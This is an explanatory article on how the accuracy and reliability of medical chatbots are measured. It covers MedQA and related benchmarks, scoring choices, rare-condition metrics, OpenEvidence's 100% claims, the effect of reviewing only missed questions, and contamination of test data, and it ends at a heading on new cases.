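# How the Accuracy and Reliability of Medical Chatbots Are Measured, and Why Published Comparisons Are Hard to Trust

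## What does it mean to call a medical chatbot accurate?

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers questions about health in ordinary language. Patients ask it about symptoms, drugs and test results, and doctors and nurses use it to look up treatments or check their own thinking about a case. Chatbot companies and academic researchers publish how often the answers are right, usually as a single percentage, and use these results to rank the systems. The percentage depends on the testers' decisions, including which questions to ask and what to count as a right answer, so two careful teams can get different results for the same product.

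Many people now act on the answers. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions by July 2026. That was up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Independent research also found heavy use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States, found that one in ten was mainly about health, more than for any other subject.

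The best count of chatbot use among clinicians is for OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from the research literature. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), covered about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who had used it. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the blog Nonalgorithmic, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured only use and did not check whether the answers were right.

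### Three kinds of system

Nearly all medical chatbots use a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model writes an answer one piece at a time, selecting each piece partly by chance from a range of likely continuations, so the same question can produce different answers. It does not look anything up unless someone has added a search step.

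General-purpose models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, are large language models built for any subject. Medicine is one of thousands of topics in their training material, and most members of the public who ask a chatbot about their health use one of these models.

Clinical AI tools are medical products that use a language model, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes from the publisher of a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. These tools usually search a collection of articles or guidelines, then give the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question, and the model writes an answer with citations. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025), a proposal for testing such services, therefore treats the citations as something to check separately. A sentence can be true but cite an article about something else, or it can accurately repeat a source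 that is out of date.

Developers train a third group of models on real or simulated conversations between doctors and patients, so that the models learn to ask about the illness before giving an opinion. One example is HuatuoGPT, a Chinese model trained partly on real doctors' replies to patients. A test that supplies one complete question and collects one answer can't measure how well these models ask for information.

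The line between clinical AI tools and general-purpose models is blurry, because a clinical tool may run on another company's general-purpose model, and general-purpose models can now search the web. The research literature is overwhelmingly about general-purpose models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Models built specifically for biomedicine accounted for 1.63% of the mentions of model families.

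### Accuracy, reliability, safety and benefit

A medical chatbot's accuracy is its agreement with a reference answer, the answer or judgement that a test counts as correct. The chatbot is reliable if the quality of its answers stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question.

Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 100 questions twice and get 80 right each time. The first gets the same 80 right on both runs. The second gets 60 right on both runs, another 20 right only on the first, and a different 20 right only on the second. Both are 80% accurate, but the second is less reliable because it got 40 of the questions right on only one run. A chatbot can also be reliable without being accurate, for example if it gives the same wrong dose every time.

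Testers can reduce some of this variation. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend running each case several times, fixing the version of the model, and starting a new conversation for each question so that earlier cases do not affect later answers. They also suggest lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. These controls are sensible for comparing models, but they make answers more consistent in testing than in ordinary use, because a worried parent on a phone cannot adjust the temperature, may be forty messages into a conversation, and will write "floppy" where the test question has "lethargic".

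A chatbot's safety depends on which errors it makes, but a plain accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight. A chatbot that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly might have confused five dates in the history of vaccination, or it might have told five people with heart attacks to lie down and rest. An answer can also match the reference answer and still do harm. For example, a chatbot might correctly state the standard dose of ibuprofen, but that dose is dangerous for someone with failing kidneys who did not mention them.

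Even an accurate answer is beneficial only if somebody reads it, understands it, acts on it and ends up better off than they would have been without it. Spichak (2026) asked several specialists about this for *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT judged the evidence insufficient to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, thought this the wrong demand to make of OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which Rodman regards as reference materials; nobody expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself. That defence is fair for a tool that a trained doctor consults and can overrule, but much weaker for a chatbot that patients use alone. McKinney and colleagues note that consumer health applications commonly involve no clinician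 and leave the decision to the user.

### Five choices behind every figure

A chatbot's measured accuracy depends on the questions, reference answer, grader, scoring rule and comparator that the evaluators choose. Each choice can change the result by more than the difference between rival products.

The test questions are the first thing to check, because a score applies only to material like that in the test. Published case reports are convenient, but they are tidier than real cases, which are often ambiguous. McKinney and colleagues recommend using consecutive real cases to capture the full range. They also warn against including later events in the case description. If a test of whether a model can recognise sepsis mentions that the patient received antibiotics, it gives away part of the answer. The test should also match what people ask. In the study of OpenEvidence that Harvard Medical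 School describes, only 13.9% of queries were about diagnosis, and treatment and management were a larger concern. A high score on diagnostic puzzles therefore covers only a small part of that use. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians are presumably less likely to notice mistakes in those answers.

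Reference answers vary a good deal in quality. Some testers use the diagnosis code already in a patient's chart, which is easy to obtain but may be wrong. If it is, a chatbot that gives the correct diagnosis is marked wrong. Other testers ask a panel of experts to try to reach a consensus. Open questions, such as how to explain a new diagnosis to a frightened patient, may have no single correct answer, so testers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

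Applying the standard to multiple-choice answers takes only an answer key. For free text, either a doctor or a second language model, called a model grader, has to judge the answers. Doctors are slow and expensive, and they may disagree with one another. Model graders are cheap enough to score thousands of answers, but McKinney and colleagues caution that a model can be strongly biased toward the output of models from its own family.

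A chatbot's accuracy score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In a hypothetical test, a chatbot reads 100 vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and lists the three most likely diagnoses for each, in order. The right diagnosis comes first in 58 answers, second or third in 24, and is missing from 18. The chatbot scores 58% if only its first diagnosis counts, and 82% if any of the three does.

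- If only a correct first choice counts, the chatbot is 58% accurate.
- If a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list counts, it is 82% accurate.
- If first place earns one point and second or third place earns half a point, the total is 58 + 12 = 70 points, or 70%.

All three figures correctly describe the same 100 answers. A rival chatbot might put the right diagnosis first 64 times, put it second or third 8 times, and miss it 28 times. Under the same rules, it would score 64%, 72% and 68%. The rival is ahead under the first rule and behind under the other two, although a two-point gap on 100 cases could easily be due to chance. A company that picks its scoring rule after seeing the results can usually find one that favors its chatbot.

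The American Medical Association (AMA) asked physicians which of 17 uses of AI they had brought into their practice. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 who answered had at least one, and another 9% were uncertain what their practice offered. A chart in the survey report adds the two groups together and labels the sum "any awareness or use". The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), describes the same 81% as physicians who use AI, "more than double" the 38% of 2023. Without the uncertain 9%, the share is slightly less than double the 2023 figure, so the headline is true only if they are counted as users.

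Finally, a score needs a point of comparison. If doctors working from memory get 65 of the invented vignettes right on the first rule, the chatbot's 58 looks poor and the rival's 64 looks about as good as the doctors' score. If the doctors can use their normal reference works, they might get 75, well above both chatbots. Trials have compared doctors with models, doctors who have a model with doctors who do not, and models alone with models and doctors together. "Outperforms physicians" could mean that a model did better than doctors, or that a model alone did better than doctors working with a model, and these results would have quite different implications for a hospital.

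### When the dangerous condition is rare

Plain accuracy is most misleading where mistakes do the most harm. In the standard example, given by McKinney and colleagues, 5% of a set of medical notes record a condition, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

A chatbot can have higher accuracy than another and still miss more patients in danger. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache, and 50 of them have a cause that can kill them, such as bleeding around the brain. Chatbot A tells everyone that the headache is harmless. It is right about the other 950 people, so its accuracy is 95%, but it would send all 50 people in danger home. Chatbot B warns 45 of the 50 people in danger, and also 95 of the 950 who are fine. It is right 45 + 855 = 900 times, so its accuracy is only 90%, but it would send home just five people in danger.

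Two other measures score people with the condition and people without it separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system correctly flags, which is 0 out of 50 (0%) for A and 45 out of 50 (90%) for B. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly clears, which is 950 out of 950 (100%) for A and 855 out of 950 (90%) for B. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for A and 90% for B, so B now ranks higher, as it should.

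B also raises many false alarms. Of its 140 alarms, only 45, about a third, are real. That fraction depends heavily on how common dangerous cases are. Testers who want enough dangerous cases to study may build a set in which half the cases are dangerous. In a set of 1,000 like that, B, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so nine in ten would be real. A's accuracy would drop from 95% to 50%. Because these figures can change when the chatbots haven't, a published accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases behind it.

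Unlike a blood test, a chatbot seldom answers yes or no. Before anyone can calculate sensitivity, a grader has to decide whether "This is probably a tension headache, but see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as a positive or a negative result.

### From exam questions to trials

The main kinds of test differ in how closely they resemble care. The table puts the most distant first.

| Test | What the testers do | What the test leaves out |
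|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, such as the MedQA set | Count how often the model picks the option in the answer key | Open questions, and patients who leave things out |
| Free-text answers, as in OpenAI's HealthBench | Have doctors or a model grader score each answer, often with a rubric | What the user does with the answer |
| Staged consultations | Have an actor or a second model play the patient | Real illness and real consequences |
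| Silent running | Run the system on current patients without showing anyone the output | Any effect on decisions |
| Randomised trials | Assign people by chance to use the chatbot or do without, then compare results | Models released since the trial began |

The first two rows are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks make it easy to repeat a test and compare models, which helps explain why most published rankings use them. Trials with users come closest to measuring benefit, but the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as the death rate, depend on so many other things that the chatbot's effect is hard to isolate. Outcomes that testers can tie firmly to the chatbot, such as whether a doctor picked the right diagnosis, matter less to patients.

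Little of the evidence comes from the study designs at the bottom of the table. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 2.5% of their 11,628 records used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and only 84 were randomised trials. For medical question answering, the category nearest to chatbots, the count was 9 out of 835 records. The trials also tested older models. The median trial used a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Slow research does not seem to be the main reason, because about 62% of the trials studied a model family that its developer had already discontinued. The trials that used a current family were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. These figures cover only papers that name a model in the title or abstract, and half of the trials that did so gave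 too little detail to establish which version they had tested.

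## What does a perfect score on a medical exam show?

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that Darwin, its new model, had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The trade press reported the score as a landmark, for example in Bruce's *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026). Darwin got every question right, but the company scored it on 660 questions, about half of the standard test.

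### The questions in MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that were free to read online, some from real licensing exams and some from mock tests. The English part has 12,723 questions based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam that doctors must pass to practise in the US. The team set aside a random tenth of these, 1,273 questions, as the test set. Google used the same 1,273 in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), and a "MedQA score" normally means a score on those questions.

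To stay within copyright rules on fair use, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each question and shuffled the remaining four. Guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 20%. This hardly matters for a strong model, since one that can answer 80% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 85% instead of 84%. The deletion matters more if it removed the most tempting wrong option.

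The following item is invented, but it has the usual form.

> A 67-year-old woman with heart failure comes to the clinic because her legs feel weak. Her doctor added a drug to her treatment three weeks ago. Her blood potassium is 6.2 mmol/L (normal range 3.5 to 5.0). Which drug is the most likely cause?
>
> A. Furosemide
> B. Amlodipine
> C. Spironolactone
> D. Atorvastatin

The answer is C, because spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium. Furosemide makes the body lose it, and the other two drugs have little effect on it. Real exam questions are longer, averaging about 117 words, but they also provide the key facts and a short list of answers. This one gives the patient's potassium level, mentions the new drug and offers only four drugs to choose from. In a clinic, the patient might say only that her legs feel heavy, and the hard part would be thinking to test her blood.

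Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Knowledge* that MedQA and similar test sets mix questions that need several steps of reasoning with questions that need only recall. A single overall score can't show which kind a model is good at.

### How scores reached the high 90s

The best system that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right, about 12 points better than guessing. The pass mark for the licensing exam is roughly 60%. ChatGPT scored at or close to that mark in a study from late 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

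MedQA scores rose quickly after that, though the models involved are all old now. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024) listed 67.0% for Google's Gemini Pro, 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine. A few months later, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, Google's successor to Med-PaLM 2. By early 2025, the highest MedQA score listed in *MedXpertQA* (2025) was 96.0%, for OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

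Some of the gains came from the way testers asked the questions. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when its prompt included five worked examples and 90.2% with a more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt. This four-point gain from the same model is much larger than the gaps between the systems in OpenEvidence's 2026 comparison.

A model that scores 96% on MedQA gets only 51 questions wrong, so the test can barely distinguish between strong models. But o1 and GPT-4o still missed most of the harder questions written for *MedXpertQA*, scoring 44.7% and 30.4% respectively.

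### 660 questions out of 1,273

OpenEvidence compared Darwin with three general-purpose models. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two wrong answers), Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five) and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six).

The 660 questions are 52% of the standard test set, so the other 613 did not count. TechTarget's article mentions only the 660, which a reader could easily take to be the whole of MedQA. Accounts of the launch say that the company removed questions it judged faulty, and that its own physicians reviewed every question that any of the tested models had missed. TechTarget mentions neither step, so this description is best treated as unconfirmed.

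Even on the 660 questions, Darwin beats Claude Fable 5 by only two. If two equally good models differ on two questions, the same model will be right on both half the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates compatible with Darwin's result, runs from zero to about 0.6%, which includes Claude Fable 5's measured error rate of 0.3%. Both calculations assume that nobody chose the questions knowing how the models had answered.

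Most clinicians who use OpenEvidence will not use Darwin, which TechTarget describes as a research preview open only to institutional partners, collaborators and academic researchers. Darwin's 100% score does not apply to the new default model, Osler, which answers in under five seconds.

### The case for removing questions

OpenEvidence had good reason to remove some questions, because MedQA contains broken ones. The Med-Gemini team had physicians recheck the entire test set for wrong answers and missing information. The team then repeatedly drew committees of three raters for each question and counted their votes. On average, the committees agreed unanimously that 3.8% of the questions lacked something needed to answer them, such as a figure or a laboratory result. Another 2.9% probably had the wrong answer marked as correct. Together, these are about 85 of the 1,273 questions.

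Similar faults appear in other medical question sets. Medical students checking questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one that asked which nerve is associated with chewing. The answer key gave the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the correct answer is the trigeminal nerve, which drives the chewing muscles. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA and three other sets. One sampled item reads, in full, "Concentration of tropicamide", followed by four numbers. Tropicamide is an eye drop that comes in more than one strength, and the physician could not tell what the question was asking.

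If 2.9% of the marked answers are wrong, a model that always picked the medically best answer would score about 97% on the full test. To score 100%, it would have to reproduce the errors in the answer key, most likely because its training data included the questions and their marked answers, a problem called contamination. A perfect score is more believable on a test cleaned of these errors than on the original.

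But the Med-Gemini review supports removing about 85 questions, and OpenEvidence's set is missing 613. A review of the questions that models missed would not easily account for the rest. Suppose each of the four models missed 5% of the full test, or 64 questions, which is more than o1 missed in early 2025. Even if no two models missed the same question, that would be 256 questions. Adding the 85 gives 341, which leaves more than 270 removals unexplained.

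A stricter standard could explain why so many questions were removed. The Med-Gemini figure for missing information counts only unanimous votes, and a rule that dropped a question after a single objection would remove many more. Such a rule can be honest, but it probably removes arguable questions along with broken ones, and arguable cases are often the ones where a doctor wants help. A list of the 613 questions, with a reason for each removal, would let outsiders judge whether the removals were justified.

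### What happens when reviewers check only the misses

A second problem with the reported review is that even competent, careful reviewers can raise a score but not lower it if they look only at missed questions.

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose also that a critical reader could object to 200 of the questions, for example because the wording is vague or a second option is defensible, and that the model scores 95% on both those 200 and the other 800. The table shows how different reviews of the questions would affect its score.

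| What the reviewers do | Questions left | Right answers left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Check all 1,000 and drop the 200 they object to | 800 | 760 | 95.0% |
| Check only the 50 misses and drop 10 | 990 | 950 | 96.0% |
| Check only the 50 misses and drop 25 | 975 | 950 | 97.4% |
| Check only the 50 misses and drop all 50 | 950 | 950 | 100% |

The full review doesn't change the score because it removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion. In the last three rows, reviewers checked only the questions the model got wrong, so every removal deletes a wrong answer, while the 190 equally objectionable questions it got right stay in the test. The model's score therefore rises as reviewers reject more questions.

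The shortcut does much less harm when the missed questions really are broken. If 40 of the 50 misses involve broken questions and the reviewers drop exactly those 40, the model scores 950 out of 960, or 99.0%. If a full review also found 160 broken questions that the model got right, the score would be 790 out of 800, or 98.8%. So the result depends on how often the reviewers throw out sound questions, which the final percentage doesn't show.

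The same procedure can also rank one model above another that is equally good. Suppose models X and Y each miss 50 of the 1,000 questions, with no overlap. If reviewers drop 40 of X's misses and 25 of Y's, 935 questions remain, and X scores 98.9% while Y scores 97.3%. This can happen without cheating, because physicians who work for the company behind X may find X's reasoning more persuasive, especially if they can see which model gave which answer.

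Reviewing the misses of every tested model, as OpenEvidence reportedly did, is fairer than reviewing only Darwin's. Still, if Darwin missed any questions in the full test, none of them are in the final 660, while two of Claude Fable 5's misses are. A better review would mix missed questions with correctly answered ones, hide the models' answers, and use physicians from outside the company. It would cost more, but the full test has only 1,273 questions, and the Med-Gemini team had already reviewed all of them.

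### The earlier claim of 100%

In August 2025, before Darwin, OpenEvidence (2025) issued a press release announcing the first AI to score 100% on the USMLE itself. The release links to an explanation of every answer on an official exam, but it does not give the number of questions or attempts. Fierce Healthcare reported at the time that GPT-5 had scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation.

The company had disclosed more two years before. In a post announcing a score above 90%, OpenEvidence (2023) said it used the official 2022 sample exam and excluded every question with an image, which left 325 questions across the three steps. It also gave fair reasons for preferring this exam to MedQA, which it described as scraped practice questions: MedQA had fewer options per question, roughly half of its questions were labelled as Step 1, which covers basic science, and its mix of topics might not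 match the real exam. The company concluded that further analysis was needed to show how MedQA scores relate to the USMLE. By September 2026 it was promoting its MedQA result, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* relayed the claim, with MedQA described as "fully-independent".

The 2023 post also opens with the claim that OpenEvidence made 31% fewer errors on the licensing exam than Med-PaLM 2, but further down it says that no direct comparison is possible because Google had reported results only for MedQA. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, an error rate of 13.5%. Reducing that rate by 31% gives 9.3%, which is consistent with a score just over 90%, so the company had apparently compared error rates from two different exams.

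Deshpande's *The Real Story Behind OpenEvidence's "100% on USMLE"* describes how SynthioLabs, a rival company that Deshpande runs, tried to reproduce the 2025 result. SynthioLabs put its own system through the exam more than fifty times and got one perfect run. It then gave OpenEvidence one of the same questions, and OpenEvidence answered wrongly. The fifty runs are more instructive than that wrong answer, which is weak evidence about OpenEvidence because a competitor reported it, it concerns a single question, and the public service may not have been running the model that took the exam.

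Suppose a system always gets 320 of 325 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other five. Its average score is 99.2%. The chance of a perfect run is one in 32 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½), so over fifty runs it has about an 80% chance of at least one perfect score. A company could truthfully announce that its system had scored 100%, and a user would still see it get some of those questions wrong. The average over all the runs would be a much better guide to what users will get.

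OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed in 2025 that a USMLE score is not the best way to evaluate the product in a clinical context. In its 2026 post, which TechTarget quotes, the company cautions that such benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to aid their own judgement.

### Changing the options

A model can pick the right answer for a poor reason. In the potassium question, it may have learned only that "spironolactone" and "high potassium" often appear together. To test for this, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". In the potassium question, this new option C would be correct because none of the other three drugs would raise her potassium. A model that can work out the effect of each drug can reject all three, but one that relies on familiar pairs may choose furosemide, which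 often appears in texts about both heart failure and potassium.

The replacement can also leave a question without a clear answer. If option D were ibuprofen, which can raise potassium too, it would become a reasonable answer once spironolactone was gone. Such questions may account for part of any drop in scores.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, combined this test with several others. They took 1,259 of the MedQA test questions and about 1,900 from two other collections, and presented each question in seven versions:

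- the original;
- the same options, with the right one always in position D;
- the options without letters;
- the options with Roman numerals in place of letters;
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options instead of the right one;
- the right option replaced by "None of the provided options";
- no options at all, so that the model has to write its own answer.

In the last version, which has no options, the potassium question has several good answers, including lisinopril, another common heart drug that raises potassium. The team left out questions that depended on their options. One language model compared each written answer with the original options, and a second checked the answers that matched none. Human reviewers inspected 300 of the matches and agreed with 95.5%.

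The main measure, called ReAcc, counts a question as correct only if the model gets all seven versions right. The table shows ReAcc beside each model's best score on any single version. The last three models are small ones adapted for medicine.

| Model | Best single version | All seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 89.0% | 45.6% |
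| Llama3-Med42-8B | 72.0% | 12.9% |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 72.1% | 11.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 69.9% | 3.3% |

These drops are large, but most of GPT-5-mini's came from one difficult format. It stayed above 80% in six versions and fell to the low 60s in the other. No model can get more questions right in all seven versions than it gets in its hardest one, so 58% is close to the most it could have scored. The result does not mean that GPT-5-mini was guessing on a third of the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues treat the seven versions as equivalent in meaning, which is plainly true of Roman numerals. But picking three wrong options, or detecting that the right one is missing, is a somewhat different task, and a model can fail it even when it has the relevant medical knowledge.

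In another test, the researchers hid the question and showed only the four options. Some of the large models still chose correctly more than half the time, though guessing would get only 25% right. A student who saw only the four drugs in the potassium question might notice that two of them are diuretics with opposite effects on potassium, and choose one of those. The models may be using similar patterns, or matching the options to text in their training material. Either way, part of an ordinary multiple-choice score does not come from reading about the patient.

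The size of the drop depends on which changes the testers make. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) describes a test with 26 variations of each MedQA question, all made by altering the answer choices. GPT-4o was the most consistent model, scoring 73% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered every version correctly. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5-mini, so its higher score almost certainly reflects a different set of changes, and the two results should not be ranked against each other.

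Scores seem to drop less for larger and newer models. In *ReMedQA*, the three small medical models lost more than four-fifths of their right answers when scored on all seven versions instead of their best single one, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B lost a little over a third and Gemini-2.5-Flash about half. Cocchieri and colleagues attribute the difference to size and found that medical training made models no more robust. However, their large models date from 2025, and OpenEvidence compared Darwin with later generations, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may hold up much better. The *ReMedQA* questions are public, and a score on all seven versions would separate these systems better than a comparison in which the runner-up missed only two of 660 questions.

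## Had the model already seen the questions?

Developers collect training text in bulk from the web, where the MedQA questions have been available for years. A model may therefore have read a test question, and perhaps its answer, during training. If it then answers correctly, readers cannot tell from the score whether it worked out the answer or remembered it.

### How test questions reach a model

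Exam questions spread as students post them, revision sites reprint them, and researchers share whole sets in easily downloaded formats. McKinney and colleagues warn that even a benchmark designed to avoid contamination may enter training data once it is public, so the risk grows as a test ages.

Published case reports carry the same risk, because a model's training text may include the diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test of one model on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The developers searched the model's training text and found passages from 51 of the cases (16.9%), all published before 2022. The model was about as accurate on the older cases as on the newer ones.

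When a test copies exam questions and case reports that the model has already seen, the score no longer measures how the model handles new patients, even if nobody meant to cheat.

Most benchmarks come with practice questions, separate from the test questions, that developers are allowed to train their models on. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, trained Google's Med-PaLM 2 on 10,178 practice questions from MedQA and 182,822 from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. This version scored 85.4% on MedQA. The better-known score of 86.5%, which was 0.4 points ahead of an unreleased version of GPT-4, came from a version fine-tuned (trained further) on MedQA alone. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was trained on the same practice questions, and such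 a small gap is weak evidence of which model had more medical knowledge.

Training on practice questions can teach a model those particular questions as well as the style of the exam. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on medical question sets could regenerate between 14% and 21% of the answer options that the researchers had removed.

A developer can also adjust the prompt to suit a benchmark. Med-PaLM 2 at first scored 75.0% on PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts. Singhal and colleagues then tried other prompts on PubMedQA's development questions, a separate set published for such work. The score rose to 79.8%, and to 81.8% when the model answered each question 11 times and the most common answer counted. They disclosed this, and it broke no rule, though it would have been an error to try the prompts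 on the test questions and report the best result. But another model tested with a standard prompt would look worse than it is.

### How much memorised questions can add

Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions in a test. It gets all 100 right, plus 720 (80%) of the other 900. Its measured score is 82%, two points too high.

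Memorisation raises the score by the memorised share of the test multiplied by the model's true error rate, here 10% × 20% = 2 percentage points. It helps only with questions the model would otherwise have missed, so memorising a tenth of the test removes a tenth of the errors.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% memorised | Score with 10% memorised | Score with 25% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
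| 80% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 96.3% |

Memorised questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X has a true accuracy of 84% and has seen none of the questions, while model Y has a true accuracy of 80%. If Y has memorised 20% of the test, it also gets right the fifth of those questions it would otherwise have missed, which adds four points (20% × 20%) and ties it with X. If it has memorised 25%, it scores 85% and ranks first. Strong models are closer together, so less memorisation is enough. If the true accuracies are 96.5% and 96.0%, the weaker model needs to have memorised only 12.5% of the test to match the stronger one.

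If X and Y have both memorised 25% of the questions, they score 88% and 85%. Their order is correct, but the gap shrinks from four points to three.

These calculations assume that the memorised questions are of average difficulty and that the model always answers them correctly. The real excess is smaller if the most widely copied questions are easy, and larger if they are hard.

### Searching the training data

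The most direct check is to search the training text for the test questions. Singhal and colleagues counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or any 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in a document used to train the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. They left the answer options out of the search because websites format them differently.

In MedQA, 12 of the 1,273 questions (0.9%) overlapped with the training data, but in MedMCQA 893 of 4,183 did (21.4%). Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% on the overlapping MedMCQA questions and 70.5% on the others. MedMCQA was the only one of nine question sets where the difference was statistically significant. If memorization caused the whole difference, it added about one point to the MedMCQA score (21.4% × 4.6 points), which is too little to explain Med-PaLM 2's lead of more than 14 points over Google's earlier model.

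The search can miss copies that differ slightly from the original. A typical MedQA question is about 700 characters long. If a copy on a website gives a different age for the patient halfway through, the matching text is split into two stretches of about 350 characters, both too short to count. When Singhal and colleagues lowered the limit to 120 characters, the MedQA overlap rose to 11.15%, or about 142 questions. Some of those may be false matches, since a list of normal laboratory values could match by itself. The differences in accuracy stayed about the same. The search will miss translations and thorough paraphrases at any character limit.

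The search also did not identify which of the matching documents gave the answer. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that counting only documents that did would lower the overlap but might reveal a larger effect on accuracy. The biggest practical limit is that few developers let outsiders search their training data.

### Asking the model to recite

Outsiders can still check whether a model has memorized a test. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the first half of each question and had it write the rest. They counted its text as a near-exact match if less than 5% of the characters differed from the real second half. In the potassium question from the previous section, the first half might stop at "Her doctor added a drug". A model that then wrote the three weeks and the potassium level of 6.2 would almost certainly have seen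 the question.

When asked to fill in missing text in questions from SQuAD 2.0, a popular reading-comprehension test, GPT-4 did so almost perfectly for 17% of them. On official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, it never matched even half of the missing text. Nori and colleagues add that this material was behind a paywall, but that applies only to the 2,173 self-assessment questions they bought. The sample exam they also used was on the exam's public website.

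A match is strong evidence that the model has seen a question, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can remember that a certain set of symptoms goes with option C without being able to recite the question. A follow-up by the same group, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), acknowledges that such tests cannot guarantee that the data was new to the model. *MedFact* (2025) also reports low overlap for nine models on Chinese medical text from a private collection, so low overlap can occur both when a model has never seen the text and when it has seen the text but cannot recite it.

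Newer models show little sign of reciting exam questions from memory. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, the first halves of 180 medical exam questions to complete. Only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word when the prompt named the benchmark, and only 4 did when it didn't.

Looser memory tests can wrongly suggest that a model has memorised a question. Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question. The best models produced a question that tested the same point about a quarter of the time. These successes may not show memorisation, because the options can reveal a lot about the question, as the four drugs in the potassium question do. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 120 of the successful reconstructions. It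 classified 107 as ones that could have been inferred from the options and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested for contamination with a quiz in which the model tries to pick out a question's original wording from altered versions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the quiz gave contamination estimates of 17.5% to 18% for exams from 2015 and 13.5% to 18% for exams from 2026. Meta released the model before the 2026 exams took place, so most of the apparent contamination in both years is probably error in the quiz.

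### New cases and the cut-off date

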